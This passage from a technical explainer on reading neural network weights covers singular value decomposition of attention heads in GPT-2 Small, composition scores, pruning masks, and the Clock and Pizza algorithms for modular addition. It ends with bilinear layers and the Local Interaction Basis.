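Nearly equal gains are a more serious problem. Changing both zeros in the matrix diag(1.01, 1) to 0.01 turns the singular vectors by about 32 degrees, while the same change to diag(2, 1) turns them by only about half a degree. Individual overlaps between components with nearly equal gains therefore mean very little.

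To fix this, you can compare subspaces. First, group the components in each layer that have similar gains. Then take the block of the overlap matrix that pairs a group from one layer with a group from the other. The singular values of this block are the cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces the two groups span. In the earlier example, where the two layers' singular vectors lie 45 degrees apart in a shared plane, all four entries of the block have size 0.71, but both singular values are 1, so the planes are identical.

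Subspaces need a higher baseline than single vectors because they have more ways to align by chance. The largest cosine between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other is about 0.5 for two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 128-dimensional space. It is about 0.55 for two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space, the sizes for attention heads in a small language model. So a researcher who searches within the spaces of two unrelated heads will find a pair of directions that seem to match fairly well.

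### Directions that the data never use

Ranking a matrix's components by gain can put them in the wrong order, because gains describe the effect on inputs of length one, while real activations may vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. Suppose the two inputs to W₁ vary independently, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for the input with gain 2 and 3 for the input with gain 1. The component with gain 2 then contributes a standard deviation of 0.2 to the hidden layer, while the component with gain 1 contributes 3.

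To correct for this, we decompose W₁C^(1/2) instead of W₁, where C is the covariance matrix of the activations entering W₁. In the example, the weighted matrix has gains of 0.2 and 3. The next matrix, W₂, receives activations with covariance W₁CW₁^T, so we decompose W₂(W₁CW₁^T)^(1/2). When the incoming activations are correlated, the weighting changes the singular directions as well as their order.

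The weighted version depends on a dataset, so its results hold only for inputs similar to those in the dataset. A component that never varies on one set of sentences may be essential on another. The unweighted version shows everything the matrix could do, including operations that never occur in practice. Using both seems sensible when activations are available.

### Why composition scores hide a match

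Attention heads are a natural place to try the procedure because heads in different layers exchange information through the residual stream. Two matrices describe each head, the OV matrix W_O W_V and the QK matrix W_Q^T W_K. A later head can use an earlier head's output in three ways. In value composition, the output changes the content that the later head moves. In query composition, it changes the queries that determine where the later head attends, and in key composition, it changes the keys that those queries are compared with.

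Researchers often measure these connections with a composition score, which Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, credit to work by Elhage and colleagues in 2021. For an earlier matrix W₁ and a later matrix W₂, with ‖·‖ standing for the Frobenius norm, the score is

‖W₂W₁‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖).

Writing both matrices as sums of singular components shows what this measures. If the gains are sₖ for W₁ and tⱼ for W₂, and Oⱼₖ is the overlap between component k of W₁ and component j of W₂, then the squared score is

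Σ tⱼ² sₖ² Oⱼₖ² / (Σ tⱼ² Σ sₖ²).

So the squared score is an average of all the squared overlaps, weighted by squared gains. For two heads with 64 components each, the average covers 4,096 pairs, so one perfect match has little effect on the score.

For heads with equal gains in 768 dimensions, a typical squared overlap with no match is 1/768, so the score is √(1/768), or about 0.036. If one pair matches perfectly, its squared overlap is 1, and the sum of all the squared overlaps rises from 5.33 to about 6.17. The score rises only to 0.039 because the other pairs dilute the match.

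| What the score compares | No match | One perfect match |
|---|---|---|
| Whole earlier head with whole later head | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| Matched component with whole later head | 0.036 | 0.125 |
| Matched component with matched component | 0.036 | 1 |

In this idealised case, 0.039 would be enough to detect the match, because the score of two random heads varies by only about 0.0004. But trained heads have unequal gains and share some directions for reasons unrelated to any particular connection. Both affect their scores and can easily hide a difference of 0.003. A match between components with small gains is even harder to detect. If both matched gains are half the typical size, the match adds only a sixteenth as much to the squared score.

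### Channels between attention heads

Merullo and colleagues found this problem in practice in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, a residual stream of 768 coordinates and no rotary embedding. Earlier work had mapped the connections the model uses for indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with the sensible next word, "Mary".

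Three kinds of head do much of the work:

- A duplicate-token head (layer 3, head 0, written 3.0) detects that "John" has appeared twice.
- Four inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) use that signal to reduce later attention to "John".
- A mover head (9.9) copies the name it attends to most, which is now "Mary".

Merullo and colleagues found that the composition scores of these connected heads were not reliably higher than those of random heads, even though the connected heads demonstrably depend on one another.

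They then decomposed each head and scored each of its components against the whole later head. Component 2 of head 8.6 (counting from zero) scored against the mover head at five standard deviations above the average for head 8.6's components. Each of the other inhibition heads also had a single dominant component. The duplicate-token head had two components that stood out in its connection to the inhibition heads. The calculation above would predict this pattern for a few good matches among many unrelated directions.

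The method found no such outliers for key composition between head 4.11, which attends to the previous word, and head 5.5, an induction head that continues patterns from earlier in the text. The connection between these heads may spread over many components or run partly through other layers, so a lack of matched components doesn't show that two heads are unconnected.

#### Removing the matched components

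To test whether the model uses these channels, Merullo and colleagues set one gain of a head's OV matrix to zero, split the result back into output and value matrices, and ran the edited model. They then measured the inhibition score, which is the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. Removing the component with the highest composition score generally lowered the inhibition score by 7–14%, but it had little effect for head 7.3.

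These drops are modest, as we might expect with three other inhibition heads intact. The reverse test is more striking. Keeping only the best-matched component of each inhibition head reduced the average inhibition score from 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping only the component with the largest gain in each head reduced it to 0.04. Four components out of 256 therefore preserved over 40% of the effect, and ranking components by gain would have missed them.

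#### Steering along one direction

A single component always writes a multiple of the same direction to the residual stream. Merullo and colleagues replaced a head's output with a chosen multiple of that direction, so the sentence no longer affected the head's output. They used 200 sentences, half with the correct name first and half with it second.

Moving one way along the direction from head 8.10 made the mover head avoid the first name, and moving the other way made it avoid the second, regardless of what the names were. The component therefore carries a position in a list rather than the identity of a word. Random heads and components outside the channel did not have this effect.

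Makelov and colleagues had warned that changing activations along a chosen direction can mislead, because it may alter a model's output through a route the model doesn't normally use. Merullo and colleagues checked for this by copying the components' activity from one sentence into a minimally different one. This removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the original answer and switched the answer in 35% of cases. On the same two measures, a baseline taken from Makelov and colleagues scored −8% and 0%, while a direction optimised for the task scored 111.5% and 45.1%. Directions read from the weights alone thus had most of the effect of a direction fitted to the task. This makes it less likely that the effect came through a route the model doesn't normally use, but doesn't rule it out.

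#### A limit on longer lists

If the channel carries a position, it should matter for lists longer than two items. The researchers wrote prompts that name N objects to buy and then name all but one of them in a different order, so the model has to supply the missing one. They made 250 prompts for each N from 3 to 20.

One direction was no longer enough to make the mover head attend to every object, but three directions, one from each inhibition head except 7.3, could select individual objects. The three-dimensional space divided into wedges, one for each position in the list. At around nine or ten objects, the wedges became small and started to break up. The model's accuracy was also poor on long lists.

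Setting the three components to the region for the correct position raised accuracy on lists of three from 64% to 86%. On lists of eight, it raised accuracy to about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves on lists of four. The researcher must already know the correct position, so the intervention can't be used to improve the model in practice, but it shows that the mover head can respond to signals that the earlier heads fail to send accurately.

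#### Finding connections without running the model

Starting from the matched component of head 7.9, the researchers used the composition scores of components to identify most of the heads in the known circuit. They judged this by eye and already knew which heads to expect.

The same search also found heads that nobody had linked to the mover head. The strongest match was component 0 of head 8.3. On a small set of artificial sentences, this head put about 35% of its attention on a noun that suited the verb (a book after "reading") and about 5% on one that didn't. But removing the component changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01. Adding a multiple of its direction raised the mover head's attention to the relevant word only from 9% to 12% on average, and the effect was inconsistent across examples. Since even the strongest match in the weights had an unclear effect, there is good reason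 to treat matching as a way to choose what to test.

There is less evidence from other models. In Pythia-160M, Merullo and colleagues found one inhibition head, and again a single component carried most of its signal. Adding the fully trained component to earlier versions of the model strengthened the inhibition. But Pythia, like many recent models, uses rotary embedding, so it has no single QK matrix to decompose. Query and key composition scores therefore can't be computed in the usual way, though value composition scores can.

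### Several functions in one head

*Talking Heads* looks for the directions that connect given pairs of heads. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025), which also uses GPT-2 Small, instead looks for the directions needed for a given task, in both attention heads and feedforward layers. Its method includes each layer's added constants in its matrix, decomposes the result and multiplies every gain by an adjustable number between 0 and 1, called a mask.

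They then train the masks while keeping the model's weights fixed. One part of the training objective keeps the masked model's predictions close to the original ones, and the other pushes the masks towards zero. Outside the QK matrices, they replace whatever a mask removes with activity from a slightly altered prompt, so that later layers still receive familiar kinds of input. Setting components to zero often gives those layers unfamiliar inputs.

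They tried this on three tasks: the one with John and Mary, choosing "he" or "she" for a named person, and completing a date range such as "from the year 1314 to the year 13" with a later year.

| Task | Directions removed | Accuracy, masked and original | Same prediction as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91.3% | 70% and 79% | 77% |
| Pronoun | 96.8% | 75% and 77% | 86% |
| Later year | 95.2% | Not reported | 33% |

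The masked models kept most of the behaviour on the first two tasks with a small fraction of the directions. On the third task, the masked model's prediction matched the original model's only a third of the time. Many years are acceptable answers, so a different answer isn't necessarily wrong, but it is harder to claim that pruning had little effect on that task.

Ahmad and colleagues also looked inside head 9.6, which earlier research had described simply as copying names. Three of the singular components in its QK matrix responded to different things. One responded 20 to 25 times as strongly to the first word of a text as to later words. Another separated names and objects from actions, with average values of +3.5 and −4.4. A third responded to names, often more strongly at the first mention than at the second. A composition score for the whole head would average over all three.

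#### A large gain that makes no difference

The pronoun task shows why gains need weighting by activations. The learned mask reduced one component of head 11.7 almost to zero, even though the component has a gain of 22.07 and writes in a direction that favours "her", "herself" and similar words. A researcher reading only the weights would probably pick it as the main source of feminine pronouns.

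The first component's activity hardly depends on the person in the sentence. It averages 0.755 when the right pronoun is "he" and 0.774 when it is "she". Multiplying the difference by the gain gives a change of about 0.4 in what the component writes. A component of head 10.9 has less than half the gain, at 9.15, but its activity goes from −0.273 to 0.652, so what it writes changes by about 8.5, roughly 20 times as much. Weighting by covariance would rank the two correctly, because covariance ignores the constant part of the activity.

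To test whether such components control the pronoun, Ahmad and colleagues replaced their activity with the average for the opposite gender. This turned 83.5% of "he" predictions into "she", but only 4.7% of "she" predictions into "he". When they doubled the strength of the change, the figures were 100% and 67%, and at five times the strength both were 100%.

The reported near-perfect control requires amplification beyond the model's normal range. At normal strength, the swap moved the score difference between the two pronouns by 3.6 for "he" sentences and 1.8 for "she" sentences. Fully turning one kind of sentence into the other would require a shift of about 5.4. By this estimate, the selected components account for roughly two thirds of the difference for "he" sentences and one third for "she" sentences, and the rest must come from elsewhere in the model.

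The masks can keep or remove singular directions but cannot rotate them. If a useful direction lies halfway between two singular vectors, which can easily happen when their gains are similar, the mask has to keep both. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say they have no formal argument for treating singular directions as the model's natural units.

### Reading a component as a list of words

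The last layer of a language model turns the residual stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary. We can apply the same readout to the output direction of any component and list the highest-scoring tokens. This connects a hidden direction to labels we already understand, as with the realigned matrices above. Researchers began reading attention heads and feedforward layers this way in 2022, and found that many components' lists had an obvious theme.

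A more recent test suggests that the lists are useful for some heads and uninformative for others. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how models respond to prompts that assert something false, such as that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, and then ask about it. Some heads favour repeating the false answer, while others favour the true one. They first measured each head's influence on different kinds of question, then read the components of its OV matrix as words.

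In Pythia-6.9B, the head that most favoured true answers (layer 20, head 18) gave words about places and languages, which were also the topics of the questions it influenced most. Another head (layer 21, head 7) mattered for questions about organisations, but its words were about food, clothing and hobbies. The head that most favoured repeating the false answer (layer 15, head 17) gave little beyond grammatical words.

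This last result makes sense if the head copies whatever word it attends to. Copying applies equally to all words, so no component needs a theme. The list of words describes only what a component writes. A head's function also depends on what it reads and when it attends, so a head without a readable list may be as important as one with a clear theme.

### Pairing the pieces of a shuffled network

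The trading firm Jane Street published a puzzle that requires a similar kind of matching on a larger scale. In Jane Street's *I dropped a neural net*, a trained network has come apart into 97 unlabelled weight matrices with their constants, and the task is to put them back in order. The network consists of blocks that each compute

x + W_out ReLU(W_in x + b_in) + b_out,

followed by a final layer.

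Park (2026), in *I Dropped a Neural Net*, divides the problem into pairing the 48 input matrices with the 48 output matrices and ordering the 48 completed blocks. There are about 10¹²² possible arrangements. For the pairing, Park uses the product W_out W_in, which has a negative diagonal when the two matrices belong to the same block. He attributes this pattern to stability conditions during training, such as dynamic isometry, in which a network neither amplifies nor shrinks its signals much. Another published solution, *Humpty Dumpty Successfully Annealed with Aid of Hungarian Algorithm and SVD* (2026), takes about three and a half minutes on a small desktop machine.

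A small example shows how the product W_out W_in can reveal which weights belong together. Consider a residual block with one input, two ReLU hidden units and no biases. Its incoming weights are 1 and −1, and its outgoing weights are −0.5 and 0.5. The block shrinks any input x to 0.5x, and the product is (−0.5)(1) + (0.5)(−1) = −1. If we instead use outgoing weights of 0.5 and 0.5 from another block, the product is 0. Neither set of weights looks special by itself, but in this example only the correct pairing gives a negative product.

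The product is useful here even though the block is not a linear segment, but it doesn't give the block's exact effect. The product is −1, while the block adds only −0.5x to its input, because the ReLU lets just one of the two hidden units through at a time.

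## What if a nonlinearity sits between the matrices?

When a nonlinearity such as ReLU sits between two matrices, we can't multiply them into one. The nonlinearity also makes the hidden basis less arbitrary, because only the order and scale of the hidden units remain free. Each matrix therefore needs a new basis on only one side, and in a shallow network we can take that basis from the embedding or the readout. *The Clock and the Pizza* reduces a trained network to a short formula in this way.

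### What the product leaves out

For any number z, ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2. If we ignore the added constants, two matrices with a ReLU between them compute

W₂ ReLU(W₁x) = ½ W₂W₁x + ½ W₂|W₁x|,

where the bars take the absolute value of each entry. The product W₂W₁ gives the first term exactly but omits the second.

The second term can be the whole computation. Suppose one input feeds two hidden units with weights 1 and −1, and both units feed the output with weight 1. The network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is |x|, but the product of its weight matrices is 1 − 1 = 0, which would wrongly imply that the output is always 0.

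### Borrowing a basis from the two ends

Suppose a matrix maps an embedding to the inputs of a layer of ReLU units. Its output side has a natural basis, the hidden units. Its input side is in an arbitrary basis because no nonlinearity separates it from the embedding. We can keep the hidden units as they are and rewrite only the input side, using the directions in which the embedding vectors vary. We can do the same for the output side of the last hidden matrix, using the directions the readout depends on.

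Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these directions. The first principal component is the direction in which a set of vectors varies most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation, and so on. The components are the singular vectors of the matrix after we subtract its average row from each row, so PCA is close to the matching procedure for linear segments.

The main example is a network that adds two numbers modulo 59. It represents each number from 0 to 58 as an embedding of 256 coordinates. It adds the embeddings of the two inputs, E_a and E_b, passes the sum through two hidden layers of 256 units each, and produces 59 scores:

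scores = W_U ReLU(b₂ + W₂ ReLU(b₁ + W₁(E_a + E_b))).

The researchers trained networks of this kind on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs for 20,000 steps, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 2. This is enough weight decay to remove almost all leftover noise from the two middle matrices. They analysed one trained network in four steps:

1. They plotted the 59 embeddings along pairs of principal components and found circles. The readout matrix W_U contained matching circles, meaning that the angle between consecutive numbers was the same in both.
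2. They removed the second ReLU. Accuracy stayed at 100%, and the loss fell slightly, from 6.20 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.89 × 10⁻⁷. Most of the values reaching this ReLU were positive, so it had almost no effect, and W₂ and W_U form a linear segment.
3. They multiplied W₁ by each principal direction v of the embedding, giving W₁v, and multiplied W₂ by each principal direction u of the readout, giving uᵀW₂.
4. They looked at the resulting numbers for each hidden unit in the first layer. Most units had only two large values, and these belonged to the same circle.

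The fourth step shows that the circles hardly interfere with one another, because nearly every unit is used for just one of them. If W₁ were random, each unit would have values of similar size on every circle.

Rewriting W₂ requires the second step. If the second ReLU had mattered, the second layer's units would also have been fixed up to order and scale, and the readout's principal directions could not have replaced them.

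### From two points on a circle to their sum

On each circle, the embedding places the number a at angle wa, where w = 2πk/59 for some whole number k. Adding the points for a and b gives

(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The sum of the two vectors points halfway between their angles, and its length depends on how far apart they are. On a 12-hour clock, 1 is at 30 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees, measured from 12, so their vector sum points to 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The hidden layer has to double that angle to 120 degrees to get the right answer, 4 o'clock.

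For the network's first circle, 44 hidden units had weights larger than 0.1 in absolute value. If (x, y) is the summed point, the first of these units computes ReLU(0.530x − 1.135y + 0.253), and the first component of the readout gives it a weight of 1.326. Call the weighted sum over all 44 units f(x, y). For a point at angle t on a circle of radius 1, the researchers found that

f(cos t, sin t) ≈ 8 cos(2t + 2).

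The listed weights confirm this. They give −3.17 at t = 0, where the formula gives −3.33, and 7.91 at t = −1, where the formula gives 8. Without the ReLU, multiplying the same weights together gives only 0.04x + 0.07y, so the product of the two matrices would have hidden almost everything this circle does.

To get the network's scores, set t = w(a + b)/2. Since 8 cos(2t + 2) is the same for opposite points on the circle, the sign of cos(w(a − b)/2) makes no difference. Its size does matter, because a ReLU unit without an added constant doubles its output when its input doubles, and the added constants here are fairly small. So f is roughly proportional to

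|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b) + 2).

The phase of 2 radians has no meaning of its own. Like singular vectors with nearly equal gains, the two principal components of a circle can lie at any angle within their plane, so we can rotate the readout's axes to remove the phase. One readout component then carries cos(w(a + b)) and the other carries sin(w(a + b)), both multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. For each candidate answer c, the readout multiplies these by cos wc and sin wc and adds the results, giving a score of

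|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is largest when c equals a + b modulo 59. The researchers call this procedure the Pizza algorithm because it works with points inside the circle and sorts them into slices.

### Why the hidden units add up to a cosine

The simplest version of the doubling step uses the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, which is off by at most 0.17. A ReLU layer can compute each absolute value with two units, so four units are enough. The trained network uses many more units and gets closer to a true cosine.

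Before this work, Nanda and colleagues had analyzed the weights of modular-addition transformers in the Fourier basis, which describes any list of 59 or 113 values as a sum of waves. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reports that they found three to eight frequencies in the weights, activations and attention. But Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) write in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that this analysis did not explain how the hidden layer computed its outputs from its inputs.

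Yip and colleagues explain this step as numerical integration, in which a sum of thin rectangles approximates the area under a curve. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with constant attention and 512 hidden units, to add modulo 59. In the network they studied most closely, almost every unit had one main frequency, which was the same in its incoming and outgoing weights. The outgoing weights had a phase (the horizontal shift of the wave) almost exactly twice that of the incoming weights. The units' phases were also spread fairly evenly around the circle.

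The sum over units then approximates an integral over all phases φ:

∫ ReLU(cos(t + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2t − wc),

taken from −π to π. With t = w(a + b)/2, the right-hand side is ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)). Each unit contributes one rectangle. The linear half of the ReLU integrates to zero here, and the absolute value supplies the whole answer.

The 44 units in the earlier network follow the same doubling rule. Each unit's two incoming weights can be drawn as an arrow with length r and direction φ, and its outgoing weight is close to r cos(2φ + 2), with φ in radians. This formula predicts all 44 outgoing weights to within 0.14. The table gives five of them.

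| Incoming weights | Direction | Length | Predicted outgoing weight | Actual outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.696, −1.249) | −61° | 1.43 | 1.42 | 1.44 |
| (−0.401, 0.167) | 157° | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| (0.252, 1.247) | 79° | 1.27 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| (−0.478, −1.072) | −114° | 1.17 | −0.47 | −0.46 |
| (−1.285, −0.644) | −153° | 1.44 | −1.41 | −1.42 |

If the directions were spread perfectly evenly, the integral would predict an amplitude of about 7.6 for these units, close to the 8 in the fitted formula. We find this reassuring because the weights come from a different architecture and research group.

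In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the sum differed from the exact integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. They also derived an upper limit on this error from the weights alone, without trying every input. That limit was much higher, 48% to 70%, because they couldn't fully account for how errors in different rectangles cancel. The pattern was common in the other networks but not universal. In 100 of the 151, every unit had matching input and output frequencies, and in 78 of those 100, the phases closely followed the doubling rule at every main frequency.

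He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found the same phase doubling in a two-layer ReLU network that adds modulo 23. Its 512 hidden units each had a single frequency and together covered all 11 possible frequencies. They describe the sum as a majority vote in which the errors of individual units cancel. They also proved, for a simplified version of training, that frequencies compete within each unit. The frequency that starts out strongest and with the best-matched phases wins, so the random starting weights determine which frequency each unit handles.

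### Where one circle fails

A single Pizza circle works poorly when a and b lie on opposite sides, because their points nearly cancel. On a 12-hour clock, the points for 1 and 7 sum to exactly zero, and so do the points for 2 and 8, although 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers. No two of 59 evenly spaced points are exactly opposite, but some pairs are close enough that their scores are too small to be reliable.

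Networks compensate by using several circles, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on the others. *The Clock and the Pizza* tested this on a transformer with constant attention by keeping only some of the circles in its embedding. The transformer answered 32.8% of the sums correctly with one circle and 91.4% with three. Its embedding also had three companion circles with doubled angles, which work best on the pairs that the main circles handle worst. With all six circles, accuracy was 100%.

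Yip and colleagues found a similar correction inside individual hidden units. The second-strongest frequency in a unit was usually twice its main frequency, and it added to the correct answer's score when the two inputs were nearly opposite. In their integral, this correction comes entirely from the linear half of the ReLU, so multiplying the matrices would recover the correction but miss the main calculation.

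The correction also changes which formula better fits the network's scores, so a formula that fits them well can be a poor guide to the steps inside. The Pizza formula explained 86% of the variance in the full scores, while the same formula without the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| explained 98%. When Yip and colleagues kept only the part of the scores that comes from absolute values, the Pizza formula explained 99% and the version without the factor explained 85%.

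### Are there one, two or many algorithms?

The formula without the extra factor belongs to the Clock algorithm that Nanda and colleagues described. The table compares the two procedures on one circle.

| Step | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Represent the inputs | Points at angles wa and wb | Points at angles wa and wb |
| Combine them | Multiply coordinates to get the point at angle w(a + b) | Add the points to get half that angle and a varying length |
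| Score candidate c | cos(w(a + b − c)) | Double the angle with absolute values, which gives the Clock score times the size of cos(w(a − b)/2) |
| Operation needed | Multiplication of the inputs | Absolute value |

Attention can supply the multiplication, so the researchers varied how much of its learned attention a transformer could use. The networks mostly learned the Pizza when they could use little of it, and mostly learned the Clock when they could use more. Wider networks needed more learned attention to learn the Clock. One transformer with 1,024 coordinates learned the Pizza even when it could use all of its learned attention.

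To tell the algorithms apart, they measured how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation among all pairs. This ratio is 0 if the score depends only on the difference, as in a pure Pizza. It was 0.17 for their example Pizza network and 0.85 for their example Clock.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that this difference doesn't mean the networks use separate algorithms. They downloaded one trained network of each type from the original project and grouped the hidden units by frequency. For the group they examined in each network, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variation in the units' inputs. Plotted on those components, the inputs filled a disc in both networks, as sums of two points on a circle should. On this evidence, even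 the Clock network's hidden layer receives a Pizza-like sum.

We think this is better evidence about what enters the hidden layer than about what the whole network does. The networks' scores still depend on a − b to different degrees. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) still uses the ratio to classify networks, and its networks had ratios between 0.976 and 0.990, well inside the Clock range.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* offers a more general description that covers both. Each hidden unit responds when the answer lies in a set of numbers that are close together on its circle. Different frequencies pick out different sets, and the correct answer is the number that belongs to all of them. The Chinese Remainder Theorem works in a similar way: if a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13,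 it must be 10. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the counts in trained networks fit this prediction well. This description can unite the algorithms partly because it does not specify how a network computes each set.

### What a known symmetry contributes

The modular-addition networks are unusually easy to interpret because we know what every input means and how the inputs relate to one another. Adding the same number to every input rotates each circle by a fixed angle. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) expresses this in complex numbers. If χ(x) = exp(2πikx/p), then χ(x + c) = χ(c) χ(x), so a shift by c only multiplies the wave by a constant. We can therefore know that waves are natural coordinates for this task before looking at any weights.

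The same approach works for some related tasks. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) finds units with a single frequency in networks that add pairs of remainders, such as one modulo 3 and one modulo 5. Knowing the structure of the task made it possible to look for the right waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) makes the related criticism that Fourier analyses of training assume a link between waves and modular addition, and so don't explain why training finds the waves.

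PCA assumes less than Fourier analysis, and it was enough to reveal the circles in the embedding and readout. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes these circles as a regular finding across studies of modular addition. However, we recognise a ring of 59 points as meaningful only because we can label the points and see that they are in order with a constant step, which we can't do with an unlabelled cloud of points from a language model.

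A known symmetry can also supply part of the answer. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) examined networks trained on sums with so many wrong labels that the networks answered only 0.40% correctly. The researchers extracted the phases of the weights and built an idealised network from them, which reached 95.8% accuracy. The phases must therefore have been in the trained weights. But the researchers supplied the idealised form themselves, which they could do only because they already knew how to solve the task.

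The original result also comes from a favourable selection of networks. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had circular embeddings, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a twisted curve in three dimensions. The researchers left those networks' algorithms for later study, so we don't know whether realigning their middle matrices would produce an equally clear pattern.

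### Layers whose weights can still be combined

Another approach is to train networks with a nonlinearity that lets us combine the matrices on either side. A bilinear layer passes its input x through two matrices, W and V, and multiplies the two results unit by unit. Hidden unit h therefore has the activation (wₕ · x)(vₕ · x), where wₕ and vₕ are its rows in W and V. A third matrix, P, combines the units into outputs. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms et al., 2025) shows how to analyse such a layer from its weights alone.

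Each output is a weighted sum of products of two inputs, so we can write it as

xᵀQx, where Q = Σₕ Pₕ wₕ vₕᵀ

and Pₕ is the weight from unit h to that output. Stacking the matrices Q for all the outputs gives a three-dimensional table of numbers, called a third-order tensor. Summing over h removes the hidden units from the description, just as multiplying the matrices in a linear segment removes its hidden basis.

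Only the symmetric part of Q affects the output, because x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are the same number. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors vᵢ with real eigenvalues λᵢ, and the output becomes

Σᵢ λᵢ (vᵢ · x)².

For example, a single hidden unit with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) multiplies its two inputs. The symmetric part of Q has rows (0, ½) and (½, 0). Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue ½, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −½. The decomposition therefore rewrites x₁x₂ as ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². No term mixes the two eigenvectors, so we can examine each one's contribution separately.

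The method needs an output direction to analyse, and a classifier's readout provides one for each class. Pearce and colleagues applied the method to small networks trained on handwritten digits and projected the eigenvectors back into pixels. The strongest ones looked like strokes. Two of those for the digit 5 detected its top bar at different heights. Only a few eigenvalues per digit were large, and keeping only a handful lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The leading eigenvectors were similar across separately trained networks of the same size, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9.

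The decomposition also showed that in networks trained without added noise, the eigenvectors concentrated on a few outlying pixels, a sign of overfitting. Adding noise to the training images gave smoother patterns that looked more like digits.

A stronger test used a puzzle with a known answer. A classifier labels an image of a digit "true" if it closely resembles a certain image of a 1 or that image with light and dark reversed. Earlier researchers had worked out the rule for a conventional network, but they needed the training images and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and decomposed the difference between its two outputs. One eigenvalue was much larger than the rest, and its eigenvector was enough for the task. Because the output depends on the square of the match between the image and the eigenvector, the same eigenvector detects both the target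 and its reverse.

They could not apply the method to the puzzle's original network because it was not bilinear, and the same limitation applies to most existing language models. Using bilinear layers in new models appears to reduce performance only slightly. In their language-model tests, these layers matched the loss of the more common gated layers for equal training time and did slightly worse for equal data. They also report a small language-model circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next word after "not". They found the layer's input and output features with sparse dictionary learning, which extracts features from activations, so the interpretation did not come from the weights alone.

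### Letting gradients choose the basis

For networks with ordinary nonlinearities, we can replace the missing matrix product with the Jacobian (the matrix of rates of change) from one layer to the next. The Jacobian equals the product of the matrices across a linear segment, but it varies with the input across a ReLU layer, so there we have to compute it over a dataset.

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, build a basis from these Jacobians. The researchers, most of them at the safety organisation Apollo Research, start at the output and work backwards through the layers. In each layer they:

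1. apply PCA to the activations, drop directions that hardly vary and rescale the rest to equal variance;
2. calculate the Jacobian to the next layer's new coordinates for every example, and stack these matrices into one tall matrix;
3. rotate the activations into the input singular directions of that matrix, drop directions that hardly affect the next layer and scale the rest by their singular values.

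The first step plays the same role as weighting by covariance in a linear segment. The last step removes directions that vary a lot but have no effect on later layers, which PCA alone would keep. The aim is for each new direction in one layer to influence only a few in the next. For a single input, the singular directions give the sparsest possible connections, but the researchers have not proved that this holds for a whole dataset.

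They compared the new basis with plain PCA. They measured sparsity by removing as many connections between layers as possible while keeping performance almost unchanged.

| Network | Connections needed | Readability of directions |
|---|---|---|
| Five transformers adding modulo 113 | Always fewer than PCA across attention; fewer in three of five across the feedforward layer | No consistent advantage |
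| Five small image classifiers | Fewer than PCA in every layer | One direction separates animals from vehicles, where PCA spreads this over several |
| GPT-2 Small | Slightly fewer in some layers, with noisy results | No better than PCA |

Modular addition is a useful test because we know what a good basis should contain. One measure is the number of directions in which a single wave explains more than 90% of the variance. PCA and the new basis gave equal or nearly equal counts in four of the five networks, but in the fifth the new basis had 13 such directions and PCA had 5. Across all five networks, PCA kept about 14 middle-layer directions that had no apparent effect on the output, while the new basis kept 3. Using gradients therefore helped to discard irrelevant directions, but not to separate the frequencies reliably.

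In image classifiers that reached only about 47% accuracy on ten classes, the method found one direction in the final layer that separated animals from vehicles almost as well as the network's own output did. When the researchers set the value along this direction to the average for the correct category, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. Some improvement was expected because they used the true labels to choose the value, but the result does confirm that the network uses the direction to classify.

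In GPT-2 Small, the first four directions mainly encoded a word's position in the text, but PCA found much the same. The other directions were hard to interpret. For instance, one responded most strongly to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and to surnames beginning with H, but this description didn't explain its weaker responses. In most layers, the researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the connections if they accepted a 0.1 rise in the loss, but that is a fairly large rise, and they could remove nearly as many with PCA.

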